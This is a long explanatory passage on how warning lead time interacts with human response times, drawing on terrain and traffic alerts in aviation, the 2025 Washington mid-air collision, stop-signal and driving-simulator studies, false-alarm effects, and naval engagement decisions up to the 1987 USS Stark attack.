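The first ground proximity warning systems, from the 1970s, measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so they gave little or no warning of a steep slope ahead. A modern terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. The best-known design, Honeywell's Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System, typically issues a caution up to about 60 seconds before the predicted impact and a warning about 30 seconds before.

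As with TCAS, the two stages call for different responses. After a caution, the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2026) recommends that the crew assess the terrain, the phase of flight and the aircraft's configuration, and adjust the flight path until the caution stops. A warning leaves no time for this assessment, and *Assessment of pilot response to EGPWS guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, calls for pilots to apply maximum thrust at once and disengage the autopilot. Under the NBAA's procedure, a terrain alert takes precedence over a simultaneous TCAS alert.

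When pilots do respond, they are often quick. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that the most common response time in a study of Honeywell alerts was two seconds, and that it was about as short for other alerts as for "Terrain, pull up". The most common time does not measure the slowest responses or count the crews who did not respond at all, so it does not establish that a warning 30 seconds ahead leaves an ample margin. The NBAA considered the response rate low enough to survey pilots about the reasons.

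False alarms may make pilots slower to respond to warnings. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* covers a UK Civil Aviation Authority study of flight recordings and incident reports from April 2005 to March 2006. The authority found seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one. The ratio was lower in the flight recordings alone, where it judged 12 of 54 warnings genuine. In both cases, a pilot who doubted a "pull up" warning was usually right, and it is dangerous for pilots to learn to doubt these warnings.

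However, pilots who don't respond to a warning aren't always making a mistake. In daylight and clear air, they can sometimes see that the aircraft will clear a ridge, and some airlines let them continue in that case. The crews who don't respond therefore include some who checked the danger and some who merely assumed there was none. Only the second group is evidence that the warning failed, and a low response rate alone doesn't show how large that group is.

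### The takeoff decision speed

During the takeoff roll, the point of no return is a place on the runway, the last point from which the aircraft can still stop before the end. Pilots can't see it, so they use a speed called V<sub>1</sub> instead. They calculate it before each flight from the aircraft's weight, the flap setting, the wind, the temperature and the length and condition of the runway. V<sub>1</sub> has to satisfy two conditions:

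- If the pilot begins to stop by V<sub>1</sub>, the aircraft can halt on the runway.
- If an engine fails just before V<sub>1</sub> and the pilot continues, the aircraft can take off and reach a set height, 35 feet on a dry runway, within the distance available.

A higher V<sub>1</sub> lengthens the distance needed to stop and shortens the distance needed to continue with a failed engine. A long enough runway allows a range of acceptable speeds, and operators often choose the one at which the two distances are equal.

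Under US certification rules, V<sub>1</sub> is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop the aircraft, such as applying the brakes. The pilot must therefore decide to stop before reaching V<sub>1</sub>, although it is often described as the speed at which the pilot decides. The calculation assumes that the engine fails at a slightly lower speed, and it includes the speed gained while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. FAA guidance requires allowing at least one second for this. The rules then add the distance that the aircraft covers in two seconds at V<sub>1</sub>, which is about 470 feet at 140 knots.

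Those two seconds don't make it safe to decide two seconds late. For example, an aircraft might have a V<sub>1</sub> of 140 knots, gain 4 knots every second, and brake at a steady 10 feet per second squared, on a runway just long enough to satisfy the rules. If the pilot starts braking two seconds after V<sub>1</sub>, the extra 470 feet almost cover the distance travelled in the meantime. But the aircraft is now at 148 knots, and the energy the brakes must absorb grows with the square of the speed, so it reaches the end of the runway still moving at about 49 knots. Even with a failed engine, the aircraft could have taken off instead.

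The accident record supports continuing the takeoff in most cases. According to a takeoff safety guide that the FAA produced with manufacturers and airlines, Western-built jets had made about 430 million takeoffs by 2003. Crews rejected about 143,000 of them, or one in 3,000, and in 97 of those rejections the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. About three quarters of rejected takeoffs began at 80 knots or less and only about 2% above 120 knots, but the fast ones produced most of the overruns. In more than half of the overruns the pilots began stopping after V<sub>1</sub>, and in roughly three quarters the engines were still giving full thrust. Burst tyres and warning lights had led crews to abandon takeoffs in aircraft that could have flown. In 2008 the captain of a Learjet in Columbia, South Carolina, rejected a takeoff above V<sub>1</sub> after tyres burst, and four of the six people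 on board died. Overrun figures leave out crews who continued and then crashed because of the fault. The guide still allows a rejection above V<sub>1</sub> if the aircraft seems unable to fly.

This is why designers suppress many alerts late in the takeoff roll. On many airliners, less serious cautions stay silent from about 80 knots until the aircraft is airborne. On some Boeing types, even the fire bell is silent from V<sub>1</sub> until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. Even a correct fire alert would be useless then, because the crew should take off before dealing with any alert, and the bell might startle them into braking. On Kuchar's curve from the previous section, such an alert would lie below the diagonal, where alerts cause more accidents than they prevent.

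### Recovery without the pilot

Pilots of fighter aircraft sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, or because they are looking at a target and have lost track of their height. A louder alarm does little for an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16s in 2014, therefore flies the recovery itself. It goes through the following steps many times a minute:

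1. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g from its present position, speed and attitude.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the terrain, it does nothing.
4. If the path would touch the buffer, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

The timing of an automatic system is close to the third philosophy in Winder and Kuchar's report, in which an alert fires when the escape becomes marginal, but the response time doesn't include delivering an alert or waiting for a pilot to notice it and decide what to do. In a dive that loses 600 feet per second, a pilot who needs two seconds to react has to get the alert at least 1,200 feet above the altitude at which an automatic system would start to recover, and a pilot who needs five seconds has to get it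 at least 3,000 feet above. Alerts that early would sound all the time in low-level flying.

Auto GCAS also avoids nuisance activations by triggering late. Test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at the last moment they considered safe, and the engineers set the trigger after that moment, so an attentive pilot will normally have pulled up before the system activates. The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots can override the system, and markers on the head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches.

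In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed from another aircraft, telling him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out as the student was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Such a count depends on judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

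The Auto GCAS design does not transfer easily to airliners. They can't pull 5 g, so their last chance to recover comes much earlier, when an attentive crew might still be flying a normal approach. Auto GCAS also protects only against the terrain on its map, not against other aircraft.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. They were at about 280 feet, and all 67 people on board died. The jet's crew had agreed a few minutes earlier to switch to runway 33, whose approach path crossed a helicopter route. The NTSB gives as the probable cause the FAA's placement of that route and the traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, an arrangement in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft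 by eye, together with the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively. The board also names the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. It lists the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. Its reconstruction makes it possible to follow those alerts almost second by second:

| Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller informs the helicopter crew of a jet circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" doesn't reach them. The instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight. |
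| 26 | A conflict alert starts on the controller's display. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | The jet's crew get a TA at 448 feet. |
| 17 | The controller orders the helicopter to pass behind the jet. A 0.8-second press of a microphone switch in the helicopter blocks most of the order. |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller approves visual separation. |
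| 6 | The instructor asks the helicopter's pilot to move left. |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull up sharply. |

The controller had 26 seconds but took six to contact the helicopter because he was finishing an exchange with another one. His display gives the same alert for every conflict, whatever its severity. He had been hearing it all evening, and it is audible in the background of 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident. The NTSB cites a 2007 analysis of 607 such alerts by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers acted on, they acted before the alert. The alert was therefore mostly redundant, which prepared controllers poorly for alerts about conflicts they had not noticed.

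The controller asked a question and gave an order three seconds later. FAA procedures provide a faster message for aircraft in unsafe proximity, called a safety alert, which gives the other aircraft's position and a direction to turn or climb, and ends with the word "immediately". Neither crew received one, and the NTSB found that such alerts could have led the crews to avert the collision. The NTSB attributes the omission partly to the workload of the controller, who was working the helicopter and airport positions together.

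The instructor in the helicopter probably mistook one of several other aircraft in line for runway 1 as the jet he was supposed to avoid. Moving left would have taken him away from that traffic. The Black Hawk had no built-in traffic display. Its crew had tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive its sound, and army pilots said they didn't watch the tablets during low flight on these routes. In terms of the inequality at the start, detection was possible but the alert did not reach the crew.

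The jet's crew got the TA on time, at the distance and closing speed of the 19-second example above. But TCAS suppresses all RAs below 900 feet on a descent, so it could not follow the TA with an order to climb. Below 400 feet it also stops announcing TAs aloud. If the TA had come about six seconds later, the jet, at its rate of descent, would have been too low for the crew to hear "Traffic, traffic." A crew who don't know about the suppression may take the absence of an RA as a good sign. Only one of the five PSA pilots investigators asked knew the height at which RAs stop.

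That left the crew with an alert on which they were not allowed to manoeuvre unless they saw the helicopter. An FAA circular estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the collision course, decide, move the controls and get a response from the aircraft. The TA gave the crew 19 seconds, but for the first nine the helicopter was probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it. If the 12.5 seconds could only start when about ten were left, the crew were about 2.5 seconds short. This assumes that both pilots were free to search, but they were turning onto the final approach at night. Investigators later put two other PSA crews through the same approach in a simulator and told them to look for traffic after the TA. One captain found himself too high and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated their workload at 7 on a ten-point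 scale, which the scale classes as not tolerable.

### Earlier alerts and lower limits

Many aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position every second through a system called ADS-B, and a suitable receiver can turn these broadcasts into spoken alerts. The NTSB found that with such a receiver, the jet's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and a second alert 35 seconds before it. The crew would not have needed to glance at the display, because the alerts include the direction in which to look. No certified receiver of this kind was available for their type of aircraft.

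Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different collision avoidance systems. They counted a near collision when the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and assumed that pilots ignore TAs and follow every first RA after five seconds. Allowing TCAS to issue RAs down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 65%. ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, cut it by more than 90% with the same 300-foot limit. As currently designed, ACAS Xa has the same height limits as existing TCAS and would only have given the crew a TA about eight seconds earlier. A version for helicopters, still in development, cut the risk by more than half, even with the jet's TCAS unchanged.

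These percentages apply to one encounter and to pilots who always comply. They don't account for needless RAs on ordinary approaches, which the limit was meant to prevent. When engineers set it, aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering RAs in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders have removed much of that problem by reporting whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. The NTSB recommends that the FAA evaluate a lower one and require it if it proves safe. It also asks for ADS-B receivers with audible alerts wherever aircraft must already broadcast, and for controller alerts that reflect the severity of the conflict.

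NTSB recommendations are not binding. The requirements the FAA had imposed by January 2026 concerned where aircraft fly. It removed the stretch of helicopter route beneath the approach in March 2025 and barred the use of runway 33 and one other runway during certain helicopter operations. It later audited helicopter charts nationwide, with corrections due by 29 October 2026, and it plans to publish stricter route design rules in December 2026. At the NTSB's hearing, an FAA official supported requiring ADS-B receivers, but the agency's January list of completed actions included no change to the timing of any alert. ACAS Xa has had a finished technical standard since 2018 and European approval since March 2025, which removed one obstacle to its use. As of the NTSB's report, no airline was flying with it and no US rule required it.

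## How fast people notice, decide and stop

Airline manuals allow pilots five seconds to act on a first order from TCAS. Measured response times vary widely between tasks. A person can cancel a key press in about a fifth of a second, while a driver in no hurry may take more than twenty seconds to resume control of an automated car.

### Cancelling a movement

Psychologists measure the shortest of these times with the stop-signal task. A participant sees an arrow and presses the matching key, left or right, as fast as possible. On a minority of trials, a stop signal appears a moment later, such as a cross that replaces the arrow, and the participant must not press. The time between the arrow and the stop signal is called the stop-signal delay.

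A successful stop leaves nothing to time, because no key goes down. Gordon Logan and William Cowan got around this in 1984 by treating each trial as a race. One process starts with the arrow and ends in a key press, and another starts with the stop signal and ends in cancellation. The participant stops successfully if

stop-signal delay + stopping time < time at which the key press would have begun

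Suppose a participant's key presses follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 milliseconds (ms) and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and stopping takes 200 ms. The share of presses that escape then depends on the delay:

| Stop-signal delay | Cancellation complete | Presses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 350 ms | 7% |
| 250 ms | 450 ms | 31% |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% |

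A signal that comes a quarter of a second later turns a participant who nearly always stops into one who usually fails.

Researchers reverse this calculation to find the stopping time. If a participant fails to stop on 31% of trials at a delay of 250 ms, they look up the time within which 31% of ordinary presses occur, which is 450 ms, and subtract the delay to get 200 ms. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends a version of this method and advises showing the stop signal on only a quarter of trials. If the signal appears more often, participants start to press later while they wait for it. This in effect gives them a short window to veto the press, so they stop more often, although their stopping is no faster.

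The model assumes that the two processes do not affect each other. *Stopping eyes and hands* presents evidence that they do, and *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* develops versions without that assumption. A more important complication for warnings is that people sometimes press the key even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, as Verbruggen and colleagues point out. This suggests that the stopping process never starts on some trials. If that happened on 10% of trials in the example, failures at a delay of 150 ms would rise from 7% to 16%. The NRC's formula for crews who act too late or wrongly combines the two kinds of failure in the same way. An earlier signal reduces late stops but does not help on trials where the stopping process never starts.

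In these experiments the arrow prompts the movement, but *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) studied movements that people start when they like. Participants played a game against a computer trained to detect the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement. They tried to press a button before the computer detected this activity and showed a stop signal. They could still cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement began. This is close to the stopping times usual for healthy young adults in the stop-signal task, as the race model would predict. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate of 130 ms from Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used a different method.

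Neither figure is a fixed boundary. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that includes the game, notes that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial and may be impossible to locate in a single trial. It warns against using such brain signals to trigger critical actions sooner, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found that people could stop a movement they had partly started if the force on the sensors had not yet crossed a threshold.

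Stopping times of this kind are a lower limit on human response times. The participants are waiting for a signal whose meaning they know, and they have only one response to make. A driver who hears an alarm has to look up and see what is wrong before acting.

### Early and late collision warnings

*Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002) measured how much an earlier warning helps a distracted driver. The researchers put 120 drivers in a moving simulator and told them they were there to judge its realism. From time to time, a voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared on a display. Twice, once at 35 mph and once at 55 mph, pressing the button also made the car in front brake hard. Other traffic made it difficult to steer around that car.

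The warning program calculated how late the driver could start braking and still stop two metres short, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. It warned one group early, by assuming gentle braking (0.40 g), and another late, by assuming hard braking (0.75 g). A third group had no warning.

| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes to warning | 0.15 s | 1.34 s | – |
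| Warning to foot off accelerator | 1.14 s | 0.76 s | – |
| Lead car brakes to foot off accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Emergencies that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |

The early warning came about 1.2 seconds sooner than the late one, but drivers lifted their foot only 0.75 seconds sooner, so about 60% of the extra lead time became margin. Drivers seem to respond more slowly to an early warning partly because the late warning often reached people who had already seen the danger and begun to react.

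The late warning halved the collisions, although drivers who got it reacted only slightly sooner on average than drivers without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The slowest responses probably explain this. Lee and colleagues sorted the emergencies into six groups by how the driver responded. In the worst group, drivers lifted their foot after an average of 3 seconds, and 85% of the emergencies ended in a collision. That group contained 24 emergencies without a warning, 7 with the late warning and 3 with the early one. The late warning seems to have helped drivers who would otherwise have noticed nothing until it was too late, and these drivers have little effect on the average reaction time.

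In the two worst groups, many of the drivers who got a warning probably responded to it but had too little time, although Lee and colleagues suggest that the warned drivers failed to comply. Of the 46 cases in which these drivers got a warning, 36 involved the late one. In the larger group, drivers lifted their foot after an average of 2.28 seconds, less than a second after a typical late warning.

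The warnings made drivers lift their foot off the accelerator sooner, but didn't make them move to the brake faster or brake harder. In the inequality, this shortens the time to notice but not the time to stop. A louder tone made no systematic difference in a further experiment. Practice reduced collisions from 38.3% of first emergencies to 12.5% of second ones. The collision rates in the table average the two, so they are probably too low for real drivers caught by surprise, few of whom have practised minutes earlier.

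The timing of a warning also affects how much drivers trust the system. *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (Abe and Richardson, 2004) compared early, middle and late alarms in a simulator. Early alarms produced the most timely responses, and drivers trusted late alarms least. Trust fell when the alarm sounded after the driver had started to brake. *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation* repeated the comparison at speeds of 40, 60 and 70 mph and two following distances, and found that promptness affected trust more than any improvement in braking did. A late alarm can therefore help a driver and still lead her to distrust the system.

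### Taking back control of an automated car

A driver who is steering can usually brake within a second or two of a warning. A driver who has been reading while the car drove itself takes longer. When an automated car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a take-over request. Take-over time is the time from that request to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or turning the wheel.

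*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds (standard deviation about 1.5 seconds), and the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, after an earlier take-over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a phone or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

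These figures are group averages, so their range understates how much individuals differ. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same results, caution that individual times could be much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) timed individual drivers in a simulator without any emergency and recorded times from about 2 to 26 seconds.

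Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a long average take-over time had a large standard deviation. Distraction can therefore increase the warning time needed by more than it increases the average take-over time. Suppose the standard deviation is always 40% of the mean, and the designer allows the mean plus two standard deviations. The allowance is then 5.4 seconds for a mean of 3 seconds, and 10.8 seconds for a mean of 6. A handheld game that raised the mean from 3 to 6 seconds would add 5.4 seconds to the warning time needed.

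*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review (Liang, 2025), cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers given more time to take over generally take longer to do so and perform better. A designer therefore can't calculate the spare time in a 20-second budget by subtracting the response time measured under a 5-second budget. The extra response time is still useful if the driver spends it looking at the road. Take-over time doesn't measure the quality of the take-over, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second without knowing where the other cars are.

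### Compliance and reliance

All of these measurements apply only if people treat the alert as worth answering. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when a warning system sounds an alert, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when the system is silent and attending to something else. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance. If so, lowering the alert threshold to avoid misses would make people more relaxed between alerts but slower to believe them.

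In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested how student pilots performed with an imperfect alert. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, to simulate flying, while a traffic display showed other aircraft and the alert warned of conflicts. In each 14-minute run, the alert made about 20 errors on 80 aircraft. Twelve pilots had a version with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve had one with four false alarms for every miss.

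With the version that gave more false alarms, pilots distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much better, scoring 3.38 against 1.89 on a scale where zero is guessing, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. The tracking result fits the theory, since pilots who trust that silence means no conflict don't need to keep checking the traffic. The evidence for lower compliance was weaker. Pilots responded about a second more slowly when the tracking task was easy, but not when it was hard. With a simple on-off alert, their response times on correct alerts even suggested higher compliance.

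Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in accuracy, and they warn against extending the result to systems with a far higher share of false alarms. About half of the aircraft in their experiment were real conflicts, so around 70% of alerts were correct even in the version with more false alarms. That share is much lower when hazards are rare. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) gives the example of a scanner that checks 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner detects 90 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 500 harmless items, or 5% of them, so only 15% of its 590 alarms are correct.

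Relying on alerts causes problems when one fails to come, and early alarms seem to make those problems worse. *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2006) found that drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to false ones and braked late when an alarm was missing. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false alarm, and a missing one made no difference to them, presumably because they had kept watching the road.

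*Effects of different alarm timings for forward collision warning system* (Abe, Itoh and Yamamura, 2009) compared alarms timed to each driver's ordinary braking with alarms at an earlier timing that was the same for everyone. The personal timing leaves the driver to do most of the watching. Drivers braked earlier with the common timing, but a missed alarm affected their braking less when the timing was personal.

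### The cry-wolf effect

The weaker response to later alerts that Paté-Cornell built into her model is often called the cry-wolf effect. The strongest recent evidence for it comes from Song (2026), who played people a warning sound before they had to locate a hazard in a road scene. When every scene contained a hazard, the sound made them faster, and earlier sounds helped more. In a second experiment, some scenes had no hazard, so some warnings were false, and the benefit disappeared whether the warnings were 80% or 50% reliable. The first experiment fairly measures how quickly a warning can work, but the second is much closer to normal driving. Kass reports in *Unnecessary alarms* that about half of all forward-collision alarms in recordings of ordinary traffic were unnecessary.

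Experienced controllers do not always behave this way. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 conflict alerts from American control centres, of which 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but there was no sign that their controllers ignored true alerts or answered them more slowly. Controllers often acted before the alert, as the analysis that the NTSB cited after the Washington collision also found. They could see the traffic and quickly check whether an alert was genuine. The cry-wolf effect is probably more dangerous where the alert is the only sign of trouble.

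People also sometimes turn an alert off, which no response-time experiment detects. Cazares recounts a case at Los Angeles International Airport, which the Los Angeles Times reported in 2006. The tower's radar system issued a false alarm, and the controllers switched off its aural alert. Two days later a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet, the closest call on the ground there in two years. The sound might not have come in time to help, but without it the alert could reach only a controller who happened to be looking at the display. The time to notice it, usually a second or two with a sound, therefore had no upper limit. After a 1987 rail collision near Baltimore that killed 15 people, investigators found that someone had wrapped tape around the warning whistle in a locomotive cab. Crews sometimes muffled the whistle because the noise annoyed them.

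*Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes an experiment with 80 drivers in which false warnings made the warning system less effective and less acceptable. Drivers tolerated an unnecessary warning more readily if they could see what had triggered it. This supports the argument for basing alerts on a visible deviation.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Someone who answers an alert usually has to leave another task, and the moment of interruption affects both tasks. Daniel McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, had 36 people play a video game in which they caught falling figures, while a simple matching task kept interrupting them. He compared four methods:

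- Immediate: the matching task takes over the screen as soon as it arises.
- Negotiated: the program announces the task, and the player chooses when to do it.
- Mediated: the program estimates how busy the player is and holds the task until a quieter moment.
- Scheduled: the tasks come at fixed intervals that the player knows in advance.

No method was best on every measure. When the program interrupted players immediately, they finished the matching tasks promptly but made more mistakes. Players who could negotiate did well overall but sometimes left the matching tasks waiting. McFarlane concluded that negotiation is better unless small differences in promptness are critical, in which case the program should interrupt immediately.

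Which of these cases applies to a warning depends on its lead time. In the disk example from the first section, the operator had 11 seconds and needed 14, so any postponement would have made things worse. If the same wipe were due in an hour, a small notice on the screen would be enough for most of that time. In the worst case, the slowest 5% of operators might need more than 84 seconds, so the notice should become an immediate interruption with at least two minutes left. A mediated alert needs the same safeguard, because the time a program holds it counts as delivery time.

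McFarlane's matching tasks were always real, so the players never had to judge whether one needed a response. His results therefore measure the harm from bad timing alone, while an actual warning system also causes harm through false alarms.

### Staged and graded alerts

Turning a quiet notice into a loud one is a form of staging, like the caution and warning of a terrain warning system. The evidence for staging is fairly good in driving. *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* found in a simulator that drivers followed the car ahead better with warnings in several stages than with a single warning. But they liked and trusted the staged version less, which matters if they can switch it off.

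A preliminary alert can also interfere with the urgent one. Simulator experiments for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, put a non-urgent message before a crash warning and varied the gap between them. The message did not necessarily slow the response to the warning, but drivers tended to react faster after longer gaps. Some evidence suggested that they responded worse when both came through the same sense, such as two sounds. An early warning stage is therefore of doubtful value if it comes just before the next stage.

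A graded alert shows the system's level of confidence. Wickens and Colcombe tested one in both of their experiments, with a middle level meaning "maybe". They expected it to help pilots divide their attention better, but it brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, it sped up responses when the tracking task was easy and slowed them when the task was hard. In the second, the visual version slowed responses when tracking was hard. The middle level appeared only for aircraft just inside or just outside the conflict distance, so pilots had to make the hardest judgements themselves when tracking already took up their attention.

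On this evidence, an extra warning level is worth having when it gives people something different to do and enough time to do it, as the two TCAS advisories usually do. If both levels lead to the same check, the extra one mostly adds interruptions.

A second check by machine spares the operator this work. In the cargo example, Cazares adds a slower, more expensive scanner that examines only the 590 items that set off the first one. It raises 108 alarms, of which 88 are correct, so the share of correct alarms rises from 15% to 81%. However, the system now misses 12 bombs instead of 10, and the second scan takes time. That delay is acceptable for cargo on the ground, but not for a driver closing on a stopped car.

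### Whether earlier is always better

In the simulators, drivers braked earlier when the alarm before a real hazard came earlier, and in Lee and colleagues' study earlier alarms also prevented more collisions. In *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems*, Abe (2005) found that late alarms could even delay braking when drivers were following at a long distance. The argument against early alerts is that people come to depend on them or learn to ignore them.

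The collision rates in Lee and colleagues' experiment make it possible to estimate how strong these effects would have to be. Suppose that every driver who depends on early warnings crashes when one fails to come, while drivers used to late warnings crash no more often than those without any. With m as the share of emergencies in which the system misses the hazard, the early warning still leads to fewer collisions if

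8.8(1 − m) + 100m < 22.5(1 − m) + 45.5m

which holds as long as m is below about 20%. Even under this pessimistic assumption, reliance alone would not justify a later warning unless the system missed one hazard in five.

Lost compliance is harder to dismiss. Let q be the share of drivers who have stopped responding to the early warning because of its false alarms, and assume that everyone still responds to the late one. The early warning is then better if

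8.8(1 − q) + 45.5q < 22.5

or if q is below about 37%. Song's result suggests that false alarms can cancel the benefit of a warning entirely, so a share of 37% is not far-fetched. Neither calculation includes the harm from needless braking, which would lower both limits.

Drivers also can't do much with a warning about a hazard that is still far away. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* also describes a city-driving experiment with 30 people, in which warnings 5 to 8 seconds before the collision improved safety most. Lee and colleagues' drivers lifted their foot in about a second, so a warning that early leaves enough time for most slow responders. For other tasks, the right lead time depends on how long the slowest people take to respond and how many false alarms they will hear before a real one.

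## Warnings and the decision to fire in naval command

When an unknown aircraft approaches a warship, the crew have to fire before it can hit them if it is hostile, and anyone who thinks it is harmless has to convince them before they fire. In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate USS Stark waited too long in the Persian Gulf, and 37 of them died. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the same waters, killing all 290 people on board.

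### From detection to launch

A ship's crew follow unknown contacts from the combat information centre, a darkened room full of radar screens. An engagement usually goes through six stages, and a correction can enter at each of them:

| Stage | What the crew do | What can still stop the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick up the contact on radar and give it a track number | Another ship or aircraft recognises the contact |
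| Identification | Query its transponder and check its course, height and radar emissions | An operator disputes the label |
| Challenge | Call it by radio and ask it to identify itself or turn away | The pilot answers or turns |
| Permission | Ask a superior, or inform one | The superior says no |
| Launch | Authorise and fire the missile | Anyone with authority orders a stop |
| Missile flight | Guide the missile to the target | The crew cut off the guidance or destroy the missile |

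Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Only friendly aircraft can answer the encrypted military version, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder or the ship's equipment may be faulty.

The last stage exists because some missiles depend on the ship's radar after launch. The SM-2, which American crews fired in both of the shootdowns described below, homes in on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target. The crew can disrupt the missile's guidance by switching the beam off, so the point of no return comes some seconds before impact rather than at launch.

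The right order for stopping an engagement depends on how far it has progressed. In American usage, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching the target. Under "cease fire", the crew stops firing but keeps tracking, and missiles already in flight may continue. "Break engage" cancels the engagement of one particular target. A superior who wants to save an aircraft after a missile has been fired at it therefore needs to give the right order, and give it in time.

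### Command by negation

American naval commanders often use command by negation, under which a subordinate acts on his own judgement, without asking permission, unless a superior forbids it in time. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers, describes this arrangement in a carrier strike group, which consists of the carrier and its escorts. One ship's captain runs the air defence, while the admiral or his battle watch captain, the officer who stands in for him, follows the battle and can overrule any action. A veto window in automation uses the same principle.

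The arrangement is meant to save time. A missile that skims the sea at just under the speed of sound covers 20 miles in about two minutes, and a captain who has to wait for an answer may lose most of that time. But the arrangement also changes what happens when no answer comes.

Suppose that a captain plans 100 engagements, 90 of them justified, and that his superior always judges correctly but answers in time in only 80% of cases. If the captain needs permission to fire, 18 justified shots never happen. If he may fire unless told not to, which is called command by negation, two mistaken shots go ahead. Command by negation is the better rule for a ship under attack. But if most of the unknown contacts are friendly jets on their way home, so that only 10 of the 100 planned shots are justified, requiring permission blocks two justified shots, while command by negation lets 18 mistaken ones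 through. The better rule depends on how many of the contacts are hostile, which can change within an hour.

### Waiting too long on USS Stark

An Iraqi jet attacked Stark on 17 May 1987. Iraq was at war with Iran and regularly attacked tankers in the Gulf, but it had not attacked American warships, and the officers on watch expected the jet to fly past. An American radar aircraft had reported the jet well before it came close. When an operator suggested challenging it by radio, the tactical action officer, who runs the combat information centre for the captain, told him to wait.

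The ship issued its first challenge at about the time the first missile left the aircraft. The pilot fired two Exocets, from roughly 22 and 15 miles, and both hit. The crew never fired at the jet or the missiles. The ship's close-in gun, which can shoot down a missile automatically, was on standby.

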